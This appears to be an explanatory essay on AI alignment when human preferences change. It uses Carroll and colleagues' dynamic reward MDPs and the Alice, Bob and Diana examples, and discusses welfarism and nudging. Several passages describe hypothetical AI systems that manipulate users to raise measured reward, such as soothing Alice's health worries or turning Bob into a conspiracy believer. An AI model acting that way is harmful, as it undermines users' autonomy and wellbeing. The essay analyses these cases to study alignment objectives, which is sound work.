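# Incomplete reward specification and normative ambiguity: why people cannot be asked for everything that matters

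## What do reward functions and normative ambiguity mean?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on people's preferences. Most alignment methods treat those preferences as fixed. Developers obtain a single reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the system takes (higher is better), and train the system to collect as much reward as it can. But people's preferences change, and talking to an AI system every day may be one cause.

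*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override her current request, but complying would defeat the purpose of her earlier one, which was meant for moments like this.

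The case is harder if the assistant helped cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it scored better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, she eats fast food without guilt, and in the end she is truly satisfied. But when she made her first request, she would have found this horrifying and called it manipulation. Should the assistant have served the earlier Alice or the later one? Stating that question precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward.

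### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts:

- a set S of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number that this step earns.

A policy π is a rule for picking actions. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over some number of steps H, called the horizon:

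E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

The E stands for an average over everything that could happen under the policy, weighted by probability. In a video game R can be the score, but there is no existing score to use when R has to stand for what Alice wants.

### Reward learning and Boltzmann rationality

The usual way around this is reward learning, in which developers infer the reward function from what people do or say. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of human behaviour can be treated as choosing an option from a set, with the choice serving as evidence about the reward. The set can be explicit, as when a person compares two robot movements, or implicit, as when a person switches a robot off. That person could have left the robot running, so the act counts as a preference for stopping over whatever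 the robot was about to do.

To get from a choice back to a reward, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to pick the better option but make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake:

probability of choosing c ∝ exp(β · R(c))

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose a salad is worth 2 to Alice and a burger 1. With β = 1, she chooses the salad with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability rises to about 95%. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, a person with β = 0 chooses at random, and a person with infinite β always takes the best option.

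Reward learning does this calculation in reverse. A developer who sees Alice choose the salad 73 times in 100, and who assumes that β = 1, concludes that the salad is worth about 1 more than the burger. The developer can recover only this gap, because rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1. The developer also can't separate the gap from β using this data, since a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 gives the same 73%.

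The same rule appears in economics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard economic model and a standard machine-learning model yield the same choice probabilities. In the economic model, people maximise utility plus random shocks that the economist cannot see, while the machine-learning model adds a bonus for randomness. Because the probabilities are the same, we cannot tell the two models apart from observed choices.

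Boltzmann rationality is also still the default for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model against it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β fixed, which treats every human error as random noise of the same size. Random noise averages out over enough answers, but the reward model learns any bias that pushes most people the same way.

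### Rewards that change

Carroll and colleagues use a modest working definition of "Alice's reward function" as whatever a state-of-the-art reward learning technique outputs when someone uses it to learn how Alice, in her present cognitive state, would evaluate any given step. Her cognitive state, written θ, is everything inside her that affects those evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They settle for this definition because they doubt that anyone could find a truer function underneath. One reason is that a learner cannot in general separate an irrational agent's rewards from its biases.

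Under this definition, reward functions will change, since applying the same technique to one person twice, eighty years apart, will almost certainly produce different outputs. What counts as a change also depends on the quality of the technique. For example, if the technique cannot distinguish a change in tastes from a change in hunger, then a person's reward function changes when they eat breakfast.

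To model such changes, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP), written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. The transition function is T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), so a single action can change both the world and the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, whereas a standard MDP has only one reward function.

Each R_θ assigns a reward to every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. This matters because a person can object now to a future in which someone has manipulated them into being happy, and a model that used only the happy future self's reward function would leave out that objection.

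We can illustrate this with invented numbers for Alice. Each evening the assistant either leaves her alone, and she is worried about her health the next day, or soothes her, and she is reassured the next day. Worried Alice gives 5 to each evening of being left alone and −10 to each evening of being soothed, while reassured Alice gives them −2 and 8. Over ten evenings, worried Alice gives "always leave her alone" a total of 50 and "always soothe her" a total of −100, while reassured Alice gives them −20 and 80.

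A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected sum of rewards when R_θ is used to evaluate every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. Alice's case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by worried Alice's numbers is the worst by reassured Alice's. If reassured Alice merely minded soothing less, and gave 3 to being left alone and −1 to soothing, the two Alices' numbers would still differ, but both would rank leaving her alone first, so the case would not be normatively ambiguous.

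### Choosing whose evaluations count

Under normative ambiguity, the designer must decide which evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues express this decision as an objective U(ξ), which gives a single score to a whole trajectory ξ, the complete record of states, cognitive states and actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected U. Choosing U is the hard part, because once it is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP (if necessary, one whose states record the full history) and standard methods apply.

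Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and three are enough to show how much depends on which one is chosen. The table applies those three to Alice, who starts out worried, over ten evenings.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Always leave her alone | Always soothe her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | 50 | −100 |
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is each evening | 50 | 62 |
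| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | 50 | 80 |

Initial reward favours leaving her alone. The other two favour soothing her, but under real-time reward the answer depends on the horizon. Over five evenings, leaving her alone scores 25 and soothing her scores 22, because her later contentment has not yet offset the first bad evening.

Developers already make this choice, usually without stating it. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, a recommender system trained on clicks comes closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sorts current methods in much the same way and concludes more generally that, once a model includes preference change, alignment is underdetermined until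 someone assumes which of the changing preferences count.

The formalism defines *influence* by comparison with a do-nothing policy, π_noop, which always takes a "no operation" action. A policy influences a person if it changes the probability distribution over how their cognitive states develop, compared with π_noop. The assistant's soothing influences Alice because she would have kept worrying if left alone. If she had been about to stop worrying anyway, her contentment would not count as the assistant's influence. The term does not imply blame, since a good therapy chatbot influences people too. The baseline can be hard to define. A news feed, for example, has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of default content is somewhat arbitrary.

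### Older kinds of unidentifiability

A quantity is unidentifiable when the available information fits several answers and gives no reason to choose one over another. Researchers have known that rewards are unidentifiable since the first work on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of reward learning that starts from observed behaviour. This older problem is easy to confuse with Alice's.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the older problem to three causes. They assume the agent always behaves optimally, with no Boltzmann noise.

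One cause of ambiguity is that rewards may be constant. If every state is worth the same to an agent, every behaviour is optimal for it, so no observation can rule out that the agent is indifferent. Another cause is that rewards can be rescaled. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same behaviour everywhere as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), just as a price is the same in dollars or in cents. Amin and Singh call both causes "representational" and regard them as unavoidable but in some ways superficial.

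The remaining cause of ambiguity is observing the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever doing so adds no steps. In one maze the two explanations predict the same paths, but they predict different paths when the walls are moved. In one rearranged maze the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which also shows how much the two squares are worth relative to each other. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would recover the reward function to any desired precision, apart from its units and the case of an indifferent agent. The number of experiments needed grows only with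 the logarithm of the number of states.

So more data solves part of the older problem, and the rest is often harmless. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) examines the standard models of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, and finds that the remaining ambiguity is usually unproblematic but too great to guarantee that a learned reward function will still work in a new environment.

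Rescaling does matter, however, when an objective adds up numbers from different cognitive states. Halving all of reassured Alice's numbers leaves her own preferences unchanged, but it lowers the real-time total for soothing from 62 to 26, so leaving her alone now has the highest total. The normative ambiguity remains after any such rescaling, because it depends only on which policies each R_θ ranks first.

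Alice's problem also remains however much data we collect. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that every R_θ is known, along with how each action changes θ. They think this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty then cannot come from ignorance of what the person would say. In the example, all four of Alice's numbers are known. Asking her again about burgers, or watching her in more restaurants, would only confirm them. It would not settle which U is right, and so what the assistant ought to do.

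Normative ambiguity means only that the person's possible reward functions disagree about the best policy. There may well be a right answer, and an onlooker may feel quite sure which reward function should be followed. Carroll and colleagues also claim that even where exactly one answer is correct, it may not be possible to identify it from the mathematical structure of the DR-MDP. They argue for this by comparing Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, whom an AI could nudge into exercise.

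## How can two situations with the same rewards call for opposite actions?

Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories. An AI system can either show him some, which would make him a believer, or do nothing. Bob now wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stopped believing.

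Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

Exposing Bob looks like manipulation, while nudging Diana looks like a trainer's job. Yet Carroll and colleagues model both cases with the same numbers:

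| | System does nothing | System influences |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfluenced self (Bob as he is now, tired Diana) | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced self (Bob as a believer, energised Diana) | −100 | 100 |

The actions also have the same effects. Doing nothing always leads to the uninfluenced self at the next step, and influencing always leads to the influenced self. Nothing outside the person changes. If we swap the labels, Bob's DR-MDP becomes Diana's.

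From this pair Carroll and colleagues argue for their Claim 1, that structure alone may not identify the right action. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Bob's case and Diana's case have the same structure. Their states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards correspond one to one.
2. An objective that depends only on structure favours corresponding actions in the two cases.
3. The right action is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.
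4. Therefore, no objective that depends only on structure favours the right action in both cases.

They adopt premise 3 only for the sake of argument. They justify it by suggesting that energised Diana may better represent her "higher self", whereas it seems that only illegitimate influence could have produced believing Bob.

### What each objective favours

Suppose each person starts as the uninfluenced self and the system acts three times. If it does nothing each time, the uninfluenced self gives a score of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and the influenced self gives −300. If it influences them each time, the uninfluenced self gives −300 and the influenced self gives 300. The two selves rank different policies first, so both cases are normatively ambiguous.

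Real-time reward, which scores each step by the self present at that step, still gives doing nothing a total of 30. Influencing gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Over two steps, influencing would total 0 and doing nothing 20, so influencing has the higher total only when there are at least three steps. Over H steps, influencing totals 100(H − 2) and doing nothing totals 10H, so the gap keeps growing as H increases.

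Final reward favours influence even sooner. Over a single step, influencing scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because the self who evaluates the action is the one it has just produced.

Initial reward favours leaving Bob alone, by 30 to −300, but only because he starts as a non-believer. If he were already a believer when the developers learned his reward function, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he drifted away by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

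They also propose a more cautious objective, ParetoUD. It excludes any policy that some self considers worse than the system doing nothing. From the rest, it selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. ParetoUD sometimes favours action. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor either way. In Bob's and Diana's cases, however, each influencing step lowers the uninfluenced self's total by 110, so the only policy left is never to act.

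| Objective | Do nothing | Influence | Favoured for Bob | Favoured for Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 | Show conspiracies | Nudge |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 | Show conspiracies | Nudge |
| ParetoUD | allowed | excluded | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Carroll and colleagues compare four more objectives. One uses the evaluations of the selves the person would have been without the system, another forbids the system to influence the person at all, and a third considers only one step at a time. If Bob and Diana start as their uninfluenced selves, all three favour leaving them alone. The fourth, privileged reward, uses a single reward function that the designer has chosen as correct. A designer who chooses the reward functions of Bob as he is now and Diana when energised will get the answers in premise 3, but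 only because the designer decided them in advance.

### Must an objective depend only on structure?

Apart from privileged reward, these objectives are formulas that someone could apply to a DR-MDP without knowing what situation it describes. To state this exactly, let f be the translation that turns Bob's case into Diana's, so that Bob as he is now becomes tired Diana, showing conspiracies becomes nudging, and so on. An objective U depends only on structure if U(ξ) = U(f(ξ)) for every trajectory ξ. The translation also preserves the transition probabilities, so under such an objective each policy for Bob has the same expected score as the corresponding policy for Diana. The best policy for one therefore corresponds to the best policy for the other, which is premise 2.

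But the definition of U(ξ) doesn't require this property, since U can depend in any way on what a trajectory records. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless say that if a combined DR-MDP starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, *any* choice of U(ξ) will lead to incorrect behaviour in at least one of the two cases.

As worded, this is false. If the combined model gives the two people separate states, the trajectory shows whose case it is. We can then define an objective that adds up the rewards given by Bob as he is now for Bob's trajectories, and those given by energised Diana for Diana's. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 30 and influencing him scores −300, while nudging Diana scores 300 and leaving her alone scores −300. This gives the answers in premise 3. If the combined model instead merges the two people into the same states, the system will treat both alike under any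 objective, because it can't observe which of them it is dealing with. The choice of U doesn't cause that problem.

The statement does hold for objectives that depend only on structure. If both starts are equally likely, such an objective must give "leave Bob alone and nudge Diana" the same score as "show Bob conspiracies and leave Diana alone", so it can never rank the right policy above its mirror image. Carroll and colleagues probably mean this narrower version, since Claim 1 includes the phrase "a generic notion of optimality" and they grant that an ad hoc objective that works is easy to pick for examples this simple. They also have a reason to focus on generic objectives, because standard practice in AI is to maximise the sum of rewards, whatever the rewards are about.

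Economists have long argued over a similar premise, welfarism. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defines it as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities of the people in it. If we replace utilities with rewards and people with selves, we get something close to the premise that only structure counts.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, derive the view from three conditions:

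- **Unlimited domain:** the method must be able to rank the options whatever the facts are.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is equally well off under two options, the options are equally good.
- **Binary independence:** the ranking of two options depends only on facts about those two, though these may be facts of any kind.

Together, the conditions rule out non-utility facts, though none of them does so by itself. For example, if we treat each person's two selves as separate people, leaving Bob alone and leaving Diana alone both score (30, −300), so by Pareto indifference they are equally good. Influencing Bob and influencing Diana both score (−300, 300), so these are equally good too. If leaving Bob alone is better than influencing him, leaving Diana alone must also be better than influencing her. Anyone who wants opposite answers for Bob and Diana has to reject one of the conditions,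 and Pareto indifference is the obvious candidate.

Blackorby and colleagues warn that a method that rejects welfarism may recommend changes that benefit no one and harm some people. But they also say that their conditions would be much less appealing without an account of well-being that covers every aspect of a good life. They want that account to correct for poor information, and they prefer to measure well-being over a whole lifetime. The rewards that a learning method extracts from Bob in one state of mind meet none of these requirements, so this defence of welfarism gives little support to the premise that only structure counts.

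Sen rejects welfarism because the source of a satisfaction can matter as well as its size. In an example he takes from John Rawls, people enjoy seeing others have less liberty. Rawls calls this pleasure wrong in itself, but Sen points out that the objection to welfarism requires only the weaker judgement that the pleasure counts for less than an equally intense pleasure from food or work. Similarly, someone can accept that the believing Bob and the energised Diana both sincerely report 100 and still give Bob's 100 less weight.

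Nudging, which means steering people's choices without removing any options, offers a similar lesson. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a kind of reasoning that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it". Someone on the sofa on a cold night would rather stay there but goes for a run because they will be glad afterwards, which seems reasonable. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she would not swap it for any other, so she too will be glad she did it. That seems a bad reason not to wait. In both examples the earlier self objects and the later self approves, but only Deborah's choice puts a child at risk of illness. Pettigrew doesn't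 assign the two examples matching numbers, so they are not a second proof of Claim 1, but they do show that earlier objection and later approval are not enough to settle what someone should do.

### Objectives for open-ended settings

Carroll and colleagues grant that ad hoc objectives work for simple examples, but point out that AI systems increasingly operate in open-ended settings with many opportunities for influence. On social media, anything a system shows people will influence them. Its designers would have to decide whether it should steer users towards or away from particular hobbies, travel interests and political parties, or try not to steer them at all. Writing a single U(ξ) by hand that behaves acceptably in every case will often be too hard.

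This conclusion is weaker than unidentifiability because it concerns how hard it is to write a good objective, not whether one exists. Designers also have options between a purely structural formula and a list of verdicts on individual cases. For example, a general rule might disregard any preference a person acquired through deception, whether it concerns hobbies or politics.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with human feedback that shifts over time, supports rules of this kind. It argues that whether an AI system should follow a change in people's preferences depends on why they changed. The system should ideally take later decisions into account if they reflect well-formed preferences, but there is a case for ignoring a change that did not come from deliberating over all the information. To apply such a rule, designers have to know what caused each change, and the reward table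 for Bob and Diana does not give the causes.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a rule that requires less knowledge of causes. It limits how far, in total, a system may shift a person's preferences from the path they would have taken under a baseline policy, and how large any single shift may be. If the same limits, baseline and measure of distance applied to both Bob and Diana, a rule loose enough to permit nudging Diana would also permit showing Bob conspiracies. Using different baselines could separate the two cases, because the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context, but someone would have to supply that context.

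### Did the choice of numbers produce the result?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity in Bob's case depends on the reward values, so a sceptic might suspect that they picked the values to get the conclusion they wanted. They answer that, in line with their working definition of a reward function, they chose values that a reward learning method could plausibly output. For example, developers might ask a person in each state of mind to put a number on every possible step. If Bob has a low opinion of conspiracy theorists, he may well report a strong preference for never seeing the material, perhaps most of all in a future where he has become one himself. The numbers are meant to allow for people reporting their preferences imperfectly.

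Normative ambiguity requires only that the uninfluenced self prefers inaction and the influenced self prefers influence, by any margin. The result for real-time reward depends more on the exact numbers. If the influenced self gave influence a reward of 20 instead of 100, influence would win only from the thirteenth step, and if it gave 10 or less, influence would never win.

Claim 1 depends on Bob's numbers matching Diana's, and here the objection has more force. Bob may be horrified at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, while a tired person's dislike of a nudge is usually milder, yet both get −100. Suppose that tired Diana gave the nudge −5. A purely structural rule could then get both cases right, for instance by influencing people only when the uninfluenced self's objection is weaker than −50. But it would do so by luck, because someone with only a mild distaste for conspiracy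 theories might also give −5, and the rule would turn that person into a believer.

Matching rewards are also easier to get than they seem. As in Alice's case, choices don't determine the scale or zero point of rewards, so if tired Diana prefers rest to a nudge at all, we can rescale and shift her numbers to get 10 and −100. A learning method could therefore output the same table for a mild aversion as for a strong one, unless its designers could put different people's numbers on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues think it quite plausible that in practice developers would learn the same or very similar values for two such cases.

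### Is it right to nudge Diana?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may be right not to want the interruption, and that perhaps the trainer should respect her autonomy. When they grade the policies each objective produces, they mark showing Bob conspiracies as undesirable and leaving him alone as desirable. For Diana, they mark nudging as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly desirable. They add that these are their own judgements and that readers may disagree.

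By those grades, a system that never acts does acceptably in both cases, and five of the eight objectives already recommend this for people who start as the uninfluenced self. So the example does not establish premise 3. Sen calls testing a principle against intuitions about particular cases a "case-implication critique", and such a critique is only as strong as those intuitions. This does limited damage to Claim 1, which requires only one pair of cases with matching structure and opposite right answers, so a clearer example could replace Diana's.

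Research on nudging helps explain why her case divides people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's paraphrase, a nudge passes this test if the person would assent to it afterwards, given all the evidence and no irrational ways of thinking. If we take what people report after being influenced at face value, nudging Diana passes, but so does showing Bob conspiracies. Both would also be satisfied if they had been left alone. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way.

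An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues see ParetoUD's condition that no self should do worse than under inaction as a generalisation of this idea. Diana refuses the nudge when she is tired, so the nudge fails this test. But in Pettigrew's version, people are still asked under idealised conditions, without temptation or other irrational influences. If tiredness is one of these influences, Diana might agree to the nudge under those conditions. Deciding whether it is one requires a position on what counts as irrational. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes the general point that nobody can call a choice flawed without some standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use people's own "purified" preferences as the standard, but behavioural economists have found that people do not have a stable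 ranking of alternatives to purify.

Knowing Diana's history would help. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes nudges that help people overcome a self-control problem from nudges that create the preferences people later use to judge those nudges. If Diana decided last month to get fit and is now too tired to follow through, the nudge helps her with a goal she already has. But if she has never cared about exercise and the nudge produces her enthusiasm, her later approval is as much a product of the influence as Bob's would be. The same reward table fits both versions of Diana, so a critic can reply that the table leaves out something the developers should have asked her about.

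## Would a complete specification remove the ambiguity?

Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on an incomplete specification. They point out that a critic could say the DR-MDP was flawed from the start, because its designers should have elicited or represented anything that helps to resolve the ambiguity. We can call this objection the incompleteness reply.

The two models leave a lot out. In both, the set S of external states has only one member, so neither can represent whether the stories Bob reads are true, or whether Diana is fitter after a month. Most people would mention these differences. The system would change Bob by misleading him with false stories, while Diana would change by exercising, which would probably improve her health. The critic says that if a model makes the two cases identical, the model is at fault.

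The reply also follows from the argument it is meant to answer. Two situations that are alike in every respect can't require opposite actions. So if the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, their cases must differ somewhere, and a description that included the difference would distinguish them.

Decision theorists have long asked for such descriptions. In 1954, Leonard Savage required that a description of the world leave "no relevant aspect undescribed" (cited in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). An MDP has a weaker requirement, which is that the state contain enough to predict the next reward and the next state (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*). Bob's model meets this requirement, since his state of mind and the system's action determine everything that happens next in it.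 But the model fails Savage's test if deception is relevant. A model can therefore contain enough for prediction but too little for deciding what the system ought to do.

### Adding facts, history or evaluations

The critic could mean three things by completing the description: adding facts about the world, adding the person's past, or adding more of the person's evaluations by asking for them. These three additions have quite different effects.

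Suppose the designers add to the state whether the stories are true. They can then ask Bob the believer a more precise question. He gave 100 to seeing conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true. If they ask him about seeing false stories that he would come to believe, he may well give −100, as Bob does now, and give 10 to not seeing them. If so, both Bobs rank doing nothing first, and the case is no longer normatively ambiguous, because they disagreed only about whether the stories were true.

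This is the strongest form of the reply, and Carroll and colleagues have some sympathy with it. They find it strange to describe a mere change of belief as a change in someone's reward function, and they mention an objective that would evaluate every step as the person would with correct beliefs. But they add that modelling beliefs separately still requires normative decisions. For example, the designers would probably want an objective that the system can't increase by deceiving the user. The designers also can't get the new fact from Bob the believer, because he would dispute the label "false". They must get it from someone else, and must decide that Bob's evaluation under that label counts for more than his evaluation under his own.

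Adding facts helps less in Diana's case. When she is tired, she already knows that exercise is good for her, and she still doesn't want the nudge. If the state recorded her fitness, the designers could tell her case from Bob's, but tired Diana and energised Diana would still disagree about the best policy.

Her past might help more, since Sunstein's distinction depends on whether she had already decided to get fit. But a trajectory begins at s₀ and θ₀, so to include her decision, the designers would have to start the model a month sooner or write her past into the first state. Storing only what happens after the start would not distinguish her from Bob, because for every history of his, such as "nothing, influence, influence", she has one with the same actions and rewards. The record would also have to describe how each influence worked, because "the system influenced Bob" is true whether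 it gave him evidence or lied to him.

The remaining option is to ask for more evaluations. The current model leaves nothing more to ask, since two selves each evaluate two actions and the developers already have all four numbers. Diana could not even report that she wants nudges when energised but not when tired, because R_θ(s, a, s′) does not include her state of mind at the time of the nudge. The developers would need a richer description before they could ask richer questions, such as how she wants her preferences to change. Her answers might resolve the disagreement between her two selves, but they might equally add to it.

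A critic might instead say that Bob's existing numbers are incomplete. If he dreads becoming a believer for good, then −100 is too mild a penalty for the step that makes him one, and the penalty should grow with the time he would remain a believer. Under real-time reward over H steps, influencing him throughout scores lower than leaving him alone only if he assigns that first step a reward below 100 − 90H, which is −170 for three steps and −800 for ten.

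Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to letting Bob choose his numbers in response to the believer's. If the believer may do the same, he will raise his until influence wins again, Bob will lower his further, and the process will never settle. The researchers compare this to strategic voting. Once each self picks numbers to win, the numbers no longer measure how much either of them minds.

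### Writing any objective as a reward

One result in the same paper seems to favour the critic. Theorem 2 states that for any objective U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. If so, a single fixed reward function can express any view about how to treat people whose preferences change. The construction has three steps:

1. Replace each state with the whole history up to that point, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t).
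2. Keep the original probabilities. Each action now leads from one history to a longer one, with the latest events added at the end.
3. Pay a reward of 0 until the final step is over, then pay U(ξ) for the complete history ξ.

Whatever the system does, its rewards add up to U(ξ), and every course of events is as likely as it was before. Each policy therefore has the same expected score in both models, so the same policies are optimal.

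If Bob starts as a non-believer and only two steps remain, there are four possible histories. The table gives the final reward for each under three objectives. The last objective, which rewards the system for influencing Bob exactly once, is invented and has no merit.

| History | Initial reward | Final reward | Exactly one influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing, influence | −90 | 0 | 1 |
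| Influence, nothing | −90 | −90 | 1 |
| Influence, influence | −200 | 200 | 0 |

Each of the three columns gives a valid MDP. A system that maximises the first does not influence Bob, one that maximises the second influences him twice, and one that maximises the third influences him once.

This requires a large number of states. The number of Bob's histories doubles with every step, reaching 1,024 after ten steps and more than a billion after thirty. Some objectives need far fewer states. Carroll and colleagues point out that for real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough.

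So the critic is right that the format of a reward function doesn't force anyone to leave out what matters, at least if the right view can be put as a U(ξ). That condition rules some views out. Abel and colleagues discuss the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of every goal as maximising a sum of rewards. They report a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function without memory can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Storing the history supplies the memory, but the preferences must still satisfy the axiom of completeness, which requires any two outcomes to be comparable. Using a U(ξ) that gives every course of events a number already assumes that they are all comparable.

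Abel and colleagues suggest that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. If Bob has no view about whether a comforting illusion is better or worse than a lonely truth, asking him again won't complete his reward function, because he has no preference to report.

The more serious limit is that someone must supply U(ξ) before the construction can begin. To fill in the last row of the table, a designer must already know how good or bad it is to influence Bob twice, which is what is in dispute. Bob now says −200 and the believer says 200. The theorem works with either number, or with one that neither of them would give, so the designer must settle on a number by other means. Carroll and colleagues accordingly say that the reduction does not help to determine U(ξ).

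The designers can enter different payments for Diana than for Bob, but they need a reason from outside the model to do it.

### Putting the state of mind into the state

In a simpler version of the same idea, the designers avoid the long histories by making θ part of the state. A state becomes a pair such as (s, tired), and one reward function depends on the pair. People's tastes often depend on context. We want an umbrella only when it rains, for example, and this raises no deep problem. Perhaps Diana's wish for a nudge depends on her energy in the same harmless way.

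The problem arises at the step where the system influences Bob, who is a non-believer before it and a believer after it. The new reward function must give this step one number, but Bob gives it −100 before the step and 100 after it. It is unclear whether the table should contain −100, 100, or their average, 0.

The most natural choice is the evaluation of the self who is present when the step begins. Carroll and colleagues observe that this is real-time reward, and that it ignores the later self for no stated reason. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. If the designers use the later self's evaluation instead, influencing him scores 200 and leaving him alone scores 20. Both versions include θ in the state, but they rank the two actions in opposite orders.

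Maximizing real-time reward can also go wrong when there is no ambiguity, as Carroll and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person now gives a reward of 10 to being left alone and 5 to being influenced, but after being influenced would give 100 to being left alone and 90 to being influenced. Both selves prefer that the system never influence them. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while influencing earns 5 + 90 + 90 = 185. The system would therefore influence the person against the preference of both selves, because the influenced self gives higher rewards.

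If putting θ in the state doesn't imply real-time reward, it implies nothing about whose evaluation counts. The designers still have a DR-MDP and no U(ξ). Carroll and colleagues think the designers are slightly worse off than before, because the notation R_θ at least shows each self's view of a step, while merging everything into one function hides the choice between those views.

### Sen's argument against welfarism

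The dispute over welfarism also bears on the incompleteness reply. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right. That left welfarism as a target. One of his cases from that year has a poor, hungry person and a rich person with plenty of food. Blackorby and colleagues present it with these figures:

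| | No change | Food goes to the poor person | The poor person tortures the rich one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Rich person | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Moving food from rich to poor raises total utility from 140 to 150 and the lowest utility from 40 to 70. Any welfarist who dislikes inequality even slightly will call this an improvement. In the last column, nobody gets any food, but the poor person is a sadist and is allowed to torture the rich one. The utilities are the same as after the transfer, so the same welfarist must rank the two equally and therefore call the torture an improvement too. Sen concludes that we should give up welfarism, along with Pareto indifference.

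This resembles the comparison of Bob with Diana, but it is a stronger objection to the incompleteness reply. Bob's numbers are whatever a learning method would extract from him, so a critic can always ask for better ones. Sen's utilities are stipulated to measure how well off each person really is, so there is no misinformation or lack of autonomy to correct. If Sen's verdict is right, even complete and accurate information about everyone's good would leave out something relevant to deciding what to do.

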